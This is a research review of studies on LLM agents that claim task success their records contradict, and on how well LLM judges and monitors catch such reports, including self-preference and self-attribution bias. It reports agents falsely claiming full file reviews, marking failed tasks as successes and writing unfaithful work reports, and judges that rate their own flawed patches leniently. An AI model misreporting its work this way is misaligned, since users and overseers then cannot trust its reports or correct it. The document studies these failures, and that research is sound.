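In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) say that an agent overclaims when its final response claims work that its transcript contradicts, regardless of intent. They gave twelve models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, file-review tasks small enough to fit in the models' context. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs the agent did not look into every file, and in 80.4% of those incomplete runs it either claimed a full review or did not disclose the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had looked into every file.

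Admissions of failure are much more reliable than claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), where coding agents build other agents, none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure contradicted the record. The nine reports that the record did not support all claimed that the work was complete.

### How often failures become successes

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, a workshop paper by Laksh Advani, reports the largest count of false successes. It uses 9,876 runs by eight model families on tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which a program compares the final state of the system with the specified one. The agents failed in 1,730 runs. Advani sorted these by checking the agent's last message against two lists of phrases, one for claims of success, such as "successfully" or "all set", and one for admissions of failure, such as "I cannot". A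 message that matched only the first list counted as a false success, and one that matched only the second counted as an honest failure. Messages that matched both lists or neither counted as ambiguous.

| Domain | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

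The share of failures that agents reported as successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which often reasoned that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. The rate was low in telecom, where the simulated customer can also check the state of the system, which may discourage false claims. But telecom is the only domain where the customer can do this, and it had just 15 false successes, so something else could explain the low rate.

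The phrase lists agreed with a human reader on 91.5% of 200 sampled failures. But they can count a true statement as a false success, because what the agent claims in a failed run may not concern what went wrong. For example, if the shop's agent refunds a customer whose return window has closed and then writes "Your refund has gone through", the message is true even though the task has failed.

AppWorld, a collection of tasks in personal apps such as email and payments, avoids the problem of wording because its agents end by writing "success" or "fail" to a database field, and separate tests check the result. Advani excluded two agent designs that never wrote "fail" and runs that ended without a status. Agents had marked 1,425 of the remaining 1,879 failures (75.8%) as successes. All 454 "fail" entries were correct, while about 71% of the 2,014 "success" entries were false. These agents ran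 on GPT-4o, GPT-4-Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder, so the rate is weak evidence about current models.

### Judges with the full task specification

Advani then tested whether five models could distinguish about 95 false successes on tau2-bench from about 105 real ones. Each judge output a verdict on whether the agent had completed the task and a confidence level, which were combined into a score. Each judge was tested with five prompts. One showed the full run, one left out the final message, one left out everything the agent had written to the customer, one added a checklist, and one included instructions to review the run turn by turn. In a further condition, three of the judges also received the task specification. The table shows AUROC, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

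| Judge | Full run | Without final message | Without agent's messages | Full run and specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.521 | 0.545 | 0.529 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.640 | 0.605 | 0.632 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.530 | 0.534 | 0.479 | 0.528 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.551 | 0.545 | not tested |
| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.554 | 0.550 | not tested |

The checklist and the turn-by-turn review did no better, with best scores of 0.576 and 0.590. Sonnet's best score was 0.640 without the specification and 0.632 with it. Advani concludes from this that judges have enough information but fail to use it.

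That comparison changes two things. The 0.640 comes from the prompt without the final message, but according to the appendix, the specification was added to the full-run prompt, on which Sonnet had scored 0.576. Compared with the full-run prompt alone, adding the specification raised Sonnet's score by 0.056 and GPT-4o's by 0.041, and lowered Llama's by 0.002. With about 200 runs, an AUROC near 0.6 has a margin of error of roughly 0.08, so the specification may have helped a little or not at all.

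The low scores are better evidence for the conclusion. According to the appendix, the specification contained the customer's scenario, the expected actions and the evaluation criteria. It did not state the expected end state directly, but the expected actions would produce it, and the log recorded the actions the agent had taken. A judge could have compared the expected actions with the recorded ones, but even Sonnet, the best of the three, did only moderately better than guessing.

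The set-up may have caused some of the difficulty. The shared instructions told every judge to return only one line with a verdict and a confidence, so a model that does not reason before replying had no room to make the comparison. The two judges that do reason first, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, never received the specification. Advani cut tool results to 300 characters for the detectors described below, and does not say whether the judges also received the shortened results. The experiment therefore shows that three models failed to use a specification when giving a one-step verdict, which is narrower than the conclusion drawn from it.

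*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tests more cleanly whether a judge checks a reply against the record. A scripted agent handles refunds on a simulated support desk, and a program inserts one fault into an otherwise correct run. The judge, a small open model called Qwen 2.5 14B, received every step with instructions to check each one. It caught all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged, such as a refund issued without an eligibility check, and raised no false alarms on 100 clean runs.

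In another 50 runs, the program added one of four invented sentences to the final reply. The judge caught an apology with a voucher in all eight runs that included it, but caught the other three sentences in only one of 42 runs. One reply ended, "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", although no subscription appeared in any tool result. The judge went through the six steps, found that the agent had followed the procedure, and passed the run with a confidence of 0.92. In 11 of its 41 misses, it mentioned the invented sentence and accepted it. The judge had read the record, but used it to check only the agent's actions and not the reply. A stronger model might do better.

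### How much confident wording explains

Advani attributes the judges' failure on tau2-bench to confident closing messages. GPT-4o, Sonnet and Llama rated runs that ended in completion phrases 0.27 to 0.36 points more complete, on a 0-to-1 scale, than runs that ended in admissions. When the judges had to separate false successes from honest failures, their AUROC fell to between 0.18 and 0.30, which means they usually rated the false success as more complete. Some of this is reasonable, since an agent that admits it could not process a refund has given the judge direct evidence of failure.

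In a small test of the effect of wording, GPT-4o took runs in which an agent had failed and said so, and rewrote the final messages to claim success without changing the tool calls. In one message, a refund that needed manual approval became one that had been "processed and approved successfully". As judges, GPT-4o and Sonnet each changed their verdict on 11 of 45 runs (24%).

Wording therefore sways some verdicts, but it cannot be the main reason the judges did so badly. The five judges' average AUROC was 0.529 when they saw the full run, 0.560 without the final message and 0.545 without any of the agent's messages. If confident wording had been hiding a difference that the judges could otherwise see, removing it should have helped much more.

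The evidence that long sequences of actions mislead judges is weaker. On AppWorld, the judges saw only a list of the agent's calls, sometimes with the task, and the best AUROC was 0.537. However, all 200 runs in this test were failures, half of which falsely claimed success and half of which honestly reported failure, so a perfect judge would reject every run with the same confidence and score 0.5. Sonnet's scores of 0.274 to 0.368 are more informative, because they show that it tended to rate the false successes as more complete. Advani says that judges took longer sequences as a sign of completion, but reports no separate figure for length. On the easiest tasks, the false successes were shorter, averaging 23 calls against 37, so a preference for longer sequences would have led judges to rate them as less complete.

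An older experiment gave the judge a reference answer and changed only the wording of the answers being judged. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) added phrases such as "I am confident that" or "I'm not sure, but" to existing answers to factual questions. The table shows the results for GPT-4's answers, 844 right and 156 wrong.

| Judge | Error | Plain wording | Confident | Hedged |
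|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Rejects right answer | 7.3% | 8.8% | 26.3% |
| | Accepts wrong answer | 17.9% | 16.7% | 11.4% |
| GPT-4-turbo | Rejects right answer | 13.5% | 13.5% | 11.5% |
| | Accepts wrong answer | 8.3% | 8.6% | 11.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | Rejects right answer | 5.0% | 9.9% | 52.2% |
| | Accepts wrong answer | 53.2% | 38.4% | 12.8% |

Hedges made most model judges reject more answers, whether right or wrong, and Llama-3-8B rejected over half of the right answers that were hedged. Confident phrases did not generally make the judges accept more wrong answers. Human judges were right 87.3% of the time with plain or confident wording and 87.0% with hedged wording. The model judges most readily accepted plain assertions, such as "Your refund has gone through." If a gate uses such a judge, an agent is more likely to pass when it leaves out honest doubts.

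Confident wording can also raise a judge's score directly. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) found that phrasing one candidate answer more assertively shifted both the judges' verdicts and their explanations. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), models judging job interviews scored confident answers 3.276 on average and hedged ones 2.610.

### A detector that counts words

Advani also built a detector that outperformed all the judges on tau2-bench without reading for meaning. It counts words and pairs of words, gives less weight to common ones, and learns from labelled runs which of them go with false success. On tasks it had not trained on, it reached an AUROC of 0.83. If people can review 10% of runs, the detector's selection would include 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge's selection. Half of the runs the detector selects would be false alarms.

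The detector had an advantage over the judges because it had trained on labelled examples from the same benchmark and they had seen none. A report's wording also partly reveals its label, since every false success contains a phrase from the list and a true success need not. Hiding the 30 most useful words and phrases lowered the detector's AUROC by only 0.001, but that check used a random split in which other runs of the same tasks appeared in the training data, so the detector could have learned which tasks usually fail.

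When the detector was trained on airline tasks and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, every version scored below 0.70 on average. A word count can help estimate how often similar messages are false, but it can't confirm whether a particular customer's refund went through. Advani therefore recommends using the detector to choose which runs to examine, and checking the system's state when more is at stake.

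### Newer judges

Stronger models that are given the record seem to do much better. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) annotated 435 reports from real programming sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. In a case from the same collection of sessions, an agent reported that its fix ensured certain database tables would exist, but its routine discarded every command that should have created them.

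GPT-6 Astra received 419 of the reports, each with the record of the work that preceded it. When simply asked to find unfaithful claims, it scored about 80% on macro-F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms and gives faithful and unfaithful reports equal weight. With guidance on how agents typically misreport their work, its score rose to 93.06%. The task was different, and these figures are not directly comparable with an AUROC. Even with the plain prompt, the model could also search the record, which Advani's one-line verdicts did not allow. Still, scoring 80% with a plain request makes it unlikely that 0.65 is a general ceiling for model judges.

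Results on phone tasks support the same conclusion. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) chose a judge by its performance on five collections of agent runs, then tested it on a sixth. Accuracy was 90.0% on one held-out collection and 90.6% on another. The remaining errors include rejecting finished work because the last screenshot does not show it.

Irrelevant features still affect judges' verdicts. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) ran twelve tests that vary features such as the order or tone of the answers. The median judge from 2026 changed 9.7 more verdicts per 100 than chance would produce, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o. The improvement in checking reports may come more from using the record better than from ignoring style.

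### When the judge can see the reasoning

When a model checks its own answer in the same conversation, it usually also has the reasoning that led to that answer. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* gave judges no reference answer and had them assess answers with and without the reasoning. The table covers 500 questions that Qwen3-8B answered, 23.2% of them correctly. The paper gives the judges' errors as shares of all answers, and the table converts them to shares of the wrong answers and of the right answers.

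| Judge | Wrong accepted, answer only | Wrong accepted, with reasoning | Right rejected, answer only | Right rejected, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 16% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 58% | 74% | 6% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 11% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 9% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 9% | 44% |

The reasoning persuaded the weaker judges but made the stronger ones more suspicious. Sonnet caught most of the wrong answers but also rejected nearly half of the right ones. When DeepSeek-V3.1, a stronger model, wrote the answers and the reasoning, every judge accepted more answers after seeing the reasoning.

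The reasoning can be useful evidence, since a false step is a reason to doubt the answer, although flawed reasoning can still lead to a right one. But a further experiment suggests that the judges responded largely to how the reasoning read. The researchers inserted four true but irrelevant sentences at the start of the reasoning, such as one about how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. The answers did not change, but the share GPT-4o accepted fell from 48.6% to 18.4%, and the share Qwen3-8B accepted fell from 91.0% to 61.0%. Replacing all four sentences with false ones lowered Qwen3-8B's rate further, to 47.6%, but raised GPT-4o's to 23.4%. The true sentences had a smaller effect on both judges when placed at the end.

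Instructions can offset some of the persuasion. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested ten judges that handle both images and text. When candidate answers came with explanations, telling the judges to be conservative in their decisions increased their rejection of wrong answers by 25%, and having them answer the question themselves first increased it by 13%. The effect varied by model, and the instruction to be conservative slightly backfired with one.

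### Reporting an error is not making it

A judge can also blame a text for a claim that the text only reports. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) describes how this produced a false finding in Rodrigues's own research. Three agents planned a trip together, and the booking agent's instructions named the wrong destination. A judge compared each agent's output with six facts about the trip and flagged each fact that the output contradicted. When every agent could read the others' messages, the share of flagged facts rose from 0.289 to 0.554. Rodrigues took the rise as a sign that the error was spreading from agent to agent, as an earlier version of the study had claimed.

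But an agent that writes "the booking record lists Lisbon, but the task says Barcelona" has mentioned a wrong destination without endorsing it. Rodrigues therefore had three other models label each fact as asserted wrongly, attributed to another source, asserted correctly or absent. The rate at which outputs mention wrong values, H(M), is then the sum of the rate at which they assert them, H(A), and the rate at which they only attribute them, H(T). The same holds for the change that sharing messages produces:

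ΔH(M) = ΔH(A) + ΔH(T)

0.1996 = −0.0208 + 0.2204

The whole increase came from agents attributing the wrong value to another source. Of 50 outputs by the booking agent's teammates, 49 attributed the wrong destination to another source, one gave the correct destination, and none asserted the wrong one. Rodrigues withdrew the earlier claim.

The new labels also come from model judges, and no person has checked them yet. In 40 later trials with shared messages and 40 without, the rate of asserted errors was 0.0505 lower with shared messages when two judges had to agree on a label, but 0.0161 higher when either judge was enough. Shared messages may therefore spread errors a little, but much less than originally estimated.

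The persuasive reasoning and the teammate's error both mislead the judge before it compares anything with the facts. A judge first has to work out which statements the writer stands behind and which of those it is supposed to check. Visible reasoning surrounds the answer with other statements, and the judge's opinion of the whole passage affects its verdict on the answer. In the travel experiment, the text repeated a false claim while disputing it, and the judge treated the claim as the text's own. A correct reference would not fix either mistake, because the judge would be comparing it with the wrong thing.

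Suppose the shop's agent corrects its error by writing, "I said your refund had gone through, but the record still shows it as pending." A judge that flags any statement that contradicts the record would reject this message, although it is accurate and the customer needs it.

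## Whether models are lenient because the work is their own

The fourth premise was that a model would judge its own message the same way it would judge someone else's. Three things can make a model approve its own bad work, and researchers have often measured them together as "self-preference."

Self-preference, strictly speaking, means choosing one's own answer over someone else's. Suppose the shop's model compares two unsigned messages about the lamp. It wrote "Your refund has gone through" itself, and another model wrote "Your refund is still pending". The shop's model shows self-preference if something about its own message leads it to choose that message despite the record.

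A model shows self-attribution bias when it rates the same item more favorably because the item appears to be its own work. For example, it might rate "Your refund has gone through" 8 out of 10 for accuracy when the message appears as its own earlier turn, but 4 out of 10 when a user pastes the same words into a new conversation.

A model can also repeat an error without favouring its own work. If it took "pending" to mean "paid" when it wrote the message, it will probably do so again when it checks it. Another model with the same misunderstanding would approve the message too.

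Reviewing the work in a fresh context removes the cue behind self-attribution bias, while using a different model as the judge avoids a model's bias toward its own answer. Neither helps with a misunderstanding that both models share.

### The same patch in a different place

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues had a model rate the same work in different contexts. They used SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs with tests that show whether a fix works, and picked bugs that a weaker model had failed to fix. The model wrote a patch for each bug and rated the patch's correctness on a ten-point scale, once in a fresh context, once in the same response as the patch and once in a later turn.

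| Where the patch appears | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Fresh context | 0.99 |
| Same response | 0.89 |
| Earlier turn | 0.92 |

The judge therefore ranked a failing patch above a passing one about 1% of the time in a fresh context, 11% in the same response and 8% in a later turn. Adding a point to every rating would not have changed these figures, because AUROC depends only on the ranking. AUROC fell because the ratings of failing patches rose more than those of passing ones, which is especially harmful when the ratings are used to decide which patches to accept.

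The paper is inconsistent about which model produced these figures. The caption of the relevant plot says that GPT-5 rated its own code and Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's code, but the text names Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge. The discrepancy doesn't affect the table, where one model rates its own patches in all three places, but it does affect a second comparison, in which AUROC stayed at 0.99 in both conversational formats when a different model had written the patches. If the caption is right, that comparison changed the judge rather than the code, and Claude Sonnet 4 may simply be less affected by the format. The wider tests are more convincing. When ten models rated their own and one another's patches, the ratings generally rose most when the judge had written the patch.

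Two readers raised further doubts on the forum LessWrong, under a post about the work titled *Self-attribution bias: when AI monitors go easy on themselves*. One asked whether the effect came from the same content appearing twice in the context. But the printed prompt for this task includes the patch only once, and repetition would not explain why the effect was so much weaker for other models' patches. The other reader noticed that most judges rated GPT-5's patches lower than those of the much smaller GPT-5-nano, even in a fresh context, and wondered how informative the ratings were. The 0.99 may therefore not hold for every judge.

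The same post reports that the models showed little systematic leniency towards their own patches in a fresh context, but were lenient when the conversation implied that the patch was theirs.

The judges saw the bug description and the patch but no test results, so it is unclear whether a model would still be lenient toward its own patch if it saw a log showing that two tests had failed.

### Telling the model who wrote it

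Simply telling judges who wrote a patch made little difference to their ratings. Khullar and colleagues gave models a patch in a fresh context and told them that it was their own, that another model had written it, or nothing about its author. Each model's average ratings under these conditions typically differed by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale. The patches were insecure and the judges rated their risk, so the result may not carry over exactly to ratings of correctness.

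Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found that labels saying who produced a piece of work affect how models rate it. They had ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each choose 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200. The models then rated the selections for qualities such as originality and coherence on a seven-point scale. Because the list supplied all the wording, no judge could recognise its own writing style. The researchers paired selections that a judge had rated about equally without labels, then presented each one both as "your own selection" and as the work of "another language model".

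All ten judges gave higher ratings to selections labelled as their own. These averaged about 4.9, compared with about 4.5 for selections with the other label, regardless of who had actually made them.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the label had a small effect in both experiments. A shift of 0.42 on a scale from 1 to 7 is 7% of the range, and half a point on a scale from 0 to 10 is 5%. Khullar and colleagues call the label's effect weak because placing the patch in the model's own turn had a much larger effect. The shift may also be more consistent when the judge is rating a matter of taste, where no fact can contradict the label. If work must reach a cut-off score to pass, a shift of this size would change the verdict only on borderline work.

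### Choosing one's own answer

A strong model can be right to prefer its own answers, because they are better than most. To separate deserved preference from the harmful kind, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used tasks with known answers: mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions from the MMLU knowledge test, and short programs. Eleven open models compared their own answers with those of seven other models, including GPT-4o. The judges saw no model names or reference answers, and replied with a single letter to choose an answer or declare a tie. They judged every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time.

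Much of the models' preference for their own answers was justified. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer and only one of the two was right, its choice was right 97% of the time in mathematics and 84% of the time on MMLU. Across the eleven models, those that did better at the tasks were also better at judging answers to them.

Harmful self-preference can occur only in comparisons where the judge's own answer is wrong and the other model's is right. Chen and colleagues define the harmful self-preference propensity as the share of these comparisons in which the judge still chooses its own answer. The table gives this share for four Qwen2.5 models, along with the share of all comparisons in which they chose their own answer.

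| Judge | Mathematics, all pairs | Mathematics, own answer wrong | MMLU, all pairs | MMLU, own answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 36% | 57% | 29% | 64% |
| 14B | 32% | 60% | 40% | 68% |
| 32B | 51% | 71% | 62% | 76% |
| 72B | 55% | 86% | 53% | 73% |

Larger models made fewer mistakes but tended to stand by them more often. The columns for all pairs are an unfair baseline because they include many pairs in which both answers are right. The natural verdict for those pairs is a tie, which lowers the share of wins.

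The 86% is also less reliable than it looks. It is an average over the seven other models, weighted equally, although Qwen2.5-72B got few mathematics problems wrong and some of these models rarely got those few right. Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong answer every time against five of the models, and about half the time against GPT-4o and Mistral Small.

The differences on MMLU are even larger. When its own answer was wrong and the other model's was right, Qwen2.5-72B always preferred its own over that of Llama-3.2-1B, a tiny model, but did so only 21% of the time against GPT-4o. If it favored answers because they were its own, its preference should not depend so much on who wrote the alternative. It seems more likely that it was judging by how good each answer looked, because a large model's wrong answer is often more polished than a tiny model's right one.

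### The case that it is mostly uncertainty

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that most reported self-preference comes from the difficulty of the questions rather than from models favoring their own work. The questions a model answers wrongly are usually hard for it. If it cannot distinguish the better of two answers and chooses at random, it will pick its own wrong answer half the time. Earlier studies would have counted all of those choices as bias.

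Their control keeps the question and the better answer, but replaces the judge's own wrong answer with a wrong answer from another model. The judge now faces an equally hard question with no answer of its own to prefer. If s(a) is the probability that the judge votes for answer a over the better one, the excess due to authorship is

E = average of [ s(own wrong answer) − s(another model's wrong answer) ].

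An excess of zero means that other models' mistakes fool the judge just as often as its own. The table shows some of the results. The third column is the published rate for the judge's own answers minus the published excess. AlpacaEval consists of open-ended requests, so "wrong" there means worse according to a panel of other models.

| Judge and task | Votes for own wrong answer | Votes for another model's wrong answer | Excess (points) |
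|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, AlpacaEval | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, AlpacaEval | 22.3% | 10.4% | 11.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 32.9% | 37.6% | −4.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 54.1% | 34.1% | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MMLU | 62.0% | 42.7% | 19.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 |

The first row illustrates the sceptical argument. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had measured self-preference as the gap between how often a judge chose its own answers and how often a panel of stronger models chose them. The gap was 41.7 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B but only 2.1 for the 14-billion-parameter version, so they concluded that larger models favour themselves less. With the control, the smallest model turns out to be guessing, and some bias remains only in the larger ones.

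Roytburg and colleagues reran the experiments of four earlier studies, including the one by Chen, Wei and colleagues, using 37,448 comparisons. On average, 89.6% of the measured self-preference disappeared. In 44% of the experiments, the judge was no more likely to vote for its own inferior answer than for another model's. When GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 judged news summaries, they were about 18 to 23 points less likely to vote for their own inferior summary than for another model's. Judges' votes were also about as uncertain when their own answer was in the pair as when it was not, as one would expect if difficulty rather than authorship drives the votes.

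This is a strong objection to any study that counts how often a model backs its own mistakes. But the 89.6% appears to be a simple average of percentage reductions, so individual judges can keep more or less than a tenth of their bias. Averaging the published reductions for the 50 combinations of judge and task outside news summaries gives almost exactly that figure. A judge with a negative excess counts as a reduction of more than 100%, so Llama-3.2-3B's 167% on MMLU helps to offset the smaller reductions of judges that are still biased. Qwen2.5-72B kept between 31% and 40% of its measured self-preference on mathematics, MMLU and programming, although the mathematics figure rests on only 20 of its errors.

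Even the remaining excess could come from repeated error rather than self-preference. A judge may rate its own wrong answer above another model's because it makes the same mistake when judging as it did when answering. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by keeping only cases in which the other model had reached the same wrong answer, so that only the explanations differed. Averaged over the three tasks with known answers, Qwen2.5-72B still favoured its own version by 8 points, Qwen2.5-32B by 12 and Llama-3.3-70B by 13. For the other eight judges, the excess was about zero or negative. Repeated error therefore doesn't fully explain the bias of the three large models that favoured their own versions. They may recognise their own writing or find their own way of explaining things easier to follow, and an unsigned comparison can't separate these two possibilities.

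Newer models also show no general tendency to favor their own work when it is unlabeled. In the story-ingredient experiment by Chae and colleagues, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores than other models' selections when there were no labels. Kimi K2.6 did so by more than a point, but nearly every other judge also ranked its selections among the best. After adjusting for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluding two judges that gave almost everything similar scores, judges scored their own selections an average of 0.003 points out of seven higher.

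*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 models on pairs of answers that two outside judges had scored almost equally. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured the other answer and three favoured neither. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most self-critical. It chose its own answer regardless of the order in which the two were shown in 19% of pairs, compared with a baseline of 42% for pairs written by others. A model's taste could produce either result, since a model that writes short answers but prefers long ones would look self-critical.

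Two smaller checks, neither designed to detect a small bias, also found little sign that models are lenient toward their own work. A model in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) scored its own summaries within 1.5 points of the consensus of three other judges. In *CAREBench* (2026), which tests child safety, judges showed no strong pattern of passing more answers from their own model family.

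The sceptical argument does not apply to self-attribution bias in the same way. Khullar and colleagues compared the same judge's ratings of the same patch, so the patch was equally hard to judge in every condition. Uncertainty may make a judge easier to influence, but something in the conversation must still cause the difference in ratings.

### Whether authors resist corrections

In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) challenge the idea of self-attribution bias more directly. They asked whether a model is reluctant to accept a correction to its own draft. The prompts for these drafts set mechanical requirements, such as writing in capital letters or including a certain word. A program, not a model, confirmed that each draft broke a requirement and that a small edit fixed the error without breaking another requirement.

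The model that wrote the draft then accepted or rejected the edit in the original conversation, where the draft appeared as the model's own turn. A model from a different family also accepted or rejected the edit, but in a fresh context. Neither model was told that a program had approved the edit.

This set-up is closer to the refund check than the other experiments on authorship, because the prompt contains the requirement that the draft has to meet, and the model can compare the two. Across 85 drafts from four mid-priced models, the models that wrote the drafts rejected 15.3% of the good edits and the other models rejected 20.4%. The difference was −5.1 points (95% confidence interval −12.9 to +2.7), so if anything models were slightly more willing to accept corrections to their own work.

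| Author of the draft | Drafts | Author rejects | Other model rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 34 | 13.7% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 19 | 17.5% | 15.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 19 | 15.8% | 29.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13 | 15.4% | 43.6% |

The table also shows the comparison's main weakness, which is that the models that wrote the drafts rejected edits at similar rates, while the rates for the other models varied fivefold. How defensive a model looks about its own draft therefore depends partly on how strict the other model is. A better comparison would give the draft to the same model in a fresh context, as Khullar and colleagues did. Guey and Bougault also say that they cannot exclude effects smaller than about 13 points.

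The models' reasons for rejecting edits to their own work show little sign of pride. In 38 of 39 cases, the model objected that the edit was inadequate or damaged something else, such as the rhyme scheme of a limerick. However, the stated reasons may not be the real ones, and GPT-4o mini, which sorted them, was also one of the models that wrote the work.

The results of the two experiments may be compatible. A model rating its own patch has to find a fault that nobody has pointed out, and if it misses the fault, it will rate the patch highly. An edit identifies the fault and offers a remedy, and the requirement is simple enough to check by reading. If so, authorship matters most when the judge has little other evidence. An order record marked "pending" should then limit the effect, and in the study by Valjakka and colleagues, small judges given reference answers did not seem to favour their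 own work. Nobody has yet tested this directly by giving current models the facts and varying whether their own work appears in a fresh context or an earlier turn.

### Why longer reasoning helped in one case and not the other

In Chen and colleagues' experiments, judges were less likely to back their own wrong answers when they reasoned before giving a verdict. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B backed its own wrong answers in 57% of cases when it replied with one letter and in 19% when it first reasoned step by step. For Qwen2.5-32B the rate fell from 71% to 56%, and for a version with further training in long reasoning the rate was 35%. Khullar and colleagues varied Claude Sonnet 4's budget for hidden reasoning, but its self-attribution bias did not consistently shrink. They tested this only on ratings of how harmful code was.

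One explanation is that reasoning lets the judge solve the problem again and compare its own answer with both candidates. This fits the finding that reasoning helped proportionally more with mathematics and programming than with the factual questions in MMLU, where reasoning can't supply a fact the model never learned. A judge can't use this method to rate how risky some code is, because there is no single answer to work out.

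The two teams also used different baselines. Chen and colleagues compared a one-letter reply with a written argument, while Khullar and colleagues varied the reasoning budget of a model that could already reason. Most of the benefit may come from the first few steps of reasoning. The version with long reasoning was also a different model that wrote its own answers, so its errors were different.

Another possibility is that reasoning improves the comparison but doesn't remove the cue of authorship, because the code is still in the model's own turn however long it thinks. Khullar and colleagues suggest that in the cases where the bias did weaken, the long reasoning may have made the work look less like the model's own.

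The control by Roytburg and colleagues complicates the first explanation. With reasoning, the excess on mathematics rose from −2.8 to 18.4 points for Qwen2.5-14B and from 9.4 to 18.9 for Qwen2.5-7B, but fell from 12.4 to 8.3 for Qwen2.5-32B. On MMLU it fell for all five judges tested. The runs with and without reasoning covered different numbers of errors, so differences in the questions may explain some of these changes. Reasoning can still make a judge more accurate overall without making it more even-handed, if the judge spots other models' mistakes more readily than its own.

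An experiment could separate these explanations by having one model judge wrong answers to problems with known solutions. Half of the answers would be the model's own, and half would come from another model that made the same mistakes. The judge would see each answer both in a fresh context and as its own earlier turn, with no reasoning, a little, or a lot. Another condition would replace the reasoning with irrelevant text of the same length.

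If reasoning helps because the model solves the problem again, false acceptances should fall by similar amounts whether the answer is its own or another model's, and whether it appears in an earlier turn or a fresh context. Irrelevant text should not help. If reasoning helps by distancing the model from its answer, the gap between the earlier turn and the fresh context should close, and irrelevant text should also narrow it. If reasoning does neither for the model's own mistakes, the model should still accept them while catching the other model's mistakes. Repeating the experiment with the correct solution in the prompt would show how much of any remaining leniency persists when the judge no longer has to work out the answer.

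## One-step verdicts and checks split into steps

Suppose the shop's agent writes a slightly longer message: "Your £40 refund for the lamp went through on Tuesday." The order record shows a £40 refund for the lamp, dated Tuesday, with the status "pending". To return one word, "accurate" or "inaccurate", the judge has to do all of this in a single call:

1. Work out what the message claims: an amount, an item, a completed payment and a day.
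2. Work out what each claim refers to, such as which order and which Tuesday.
3. Find the part of the record that bears on each claim.
4. Interpret it, for example by recognising that a pending refund has not gone through.
5. Compare each claim with the record.
6. Combine the results, so that one false claim makes the whole message inaccurate.

A one-word reply doesn't show which of these operations went wrong. The last one is a known weak point. Three of the four details in the message match the record, and *CREDENCE* (2026) describes how strong support for two parts of a claim can outweigh a contradiction in the third. In the error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), a model likewise accepted multi-part claims based on evidence for only some of their parts.

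The fourth operation is easy when the record is a single word, but it can be the hardest part when the record is an image or a long document. To check its own description of an X-ray, a model has to read the X-ray again. Checking is then no easier than answering, and the model may repeat its mistake.

### When checking repeats the original task

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with medical images. A model answered a question about an image. The same model then saw the image, the question and its answer in a fresh context, and judged whether the answer was correct. It did not see the reference answer, which the researchers used only for scoring. They tested six open-weight models on five collections of questions. The models have only roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters, so the rates may not apply to current leading models.

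On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers. Of all their verdicts, 48.5% were wrong. Medical images seem unusually hard to check, since in a smaller comparison the false acceptance rate was 22 to 34 percentage points higher for them than for general images.

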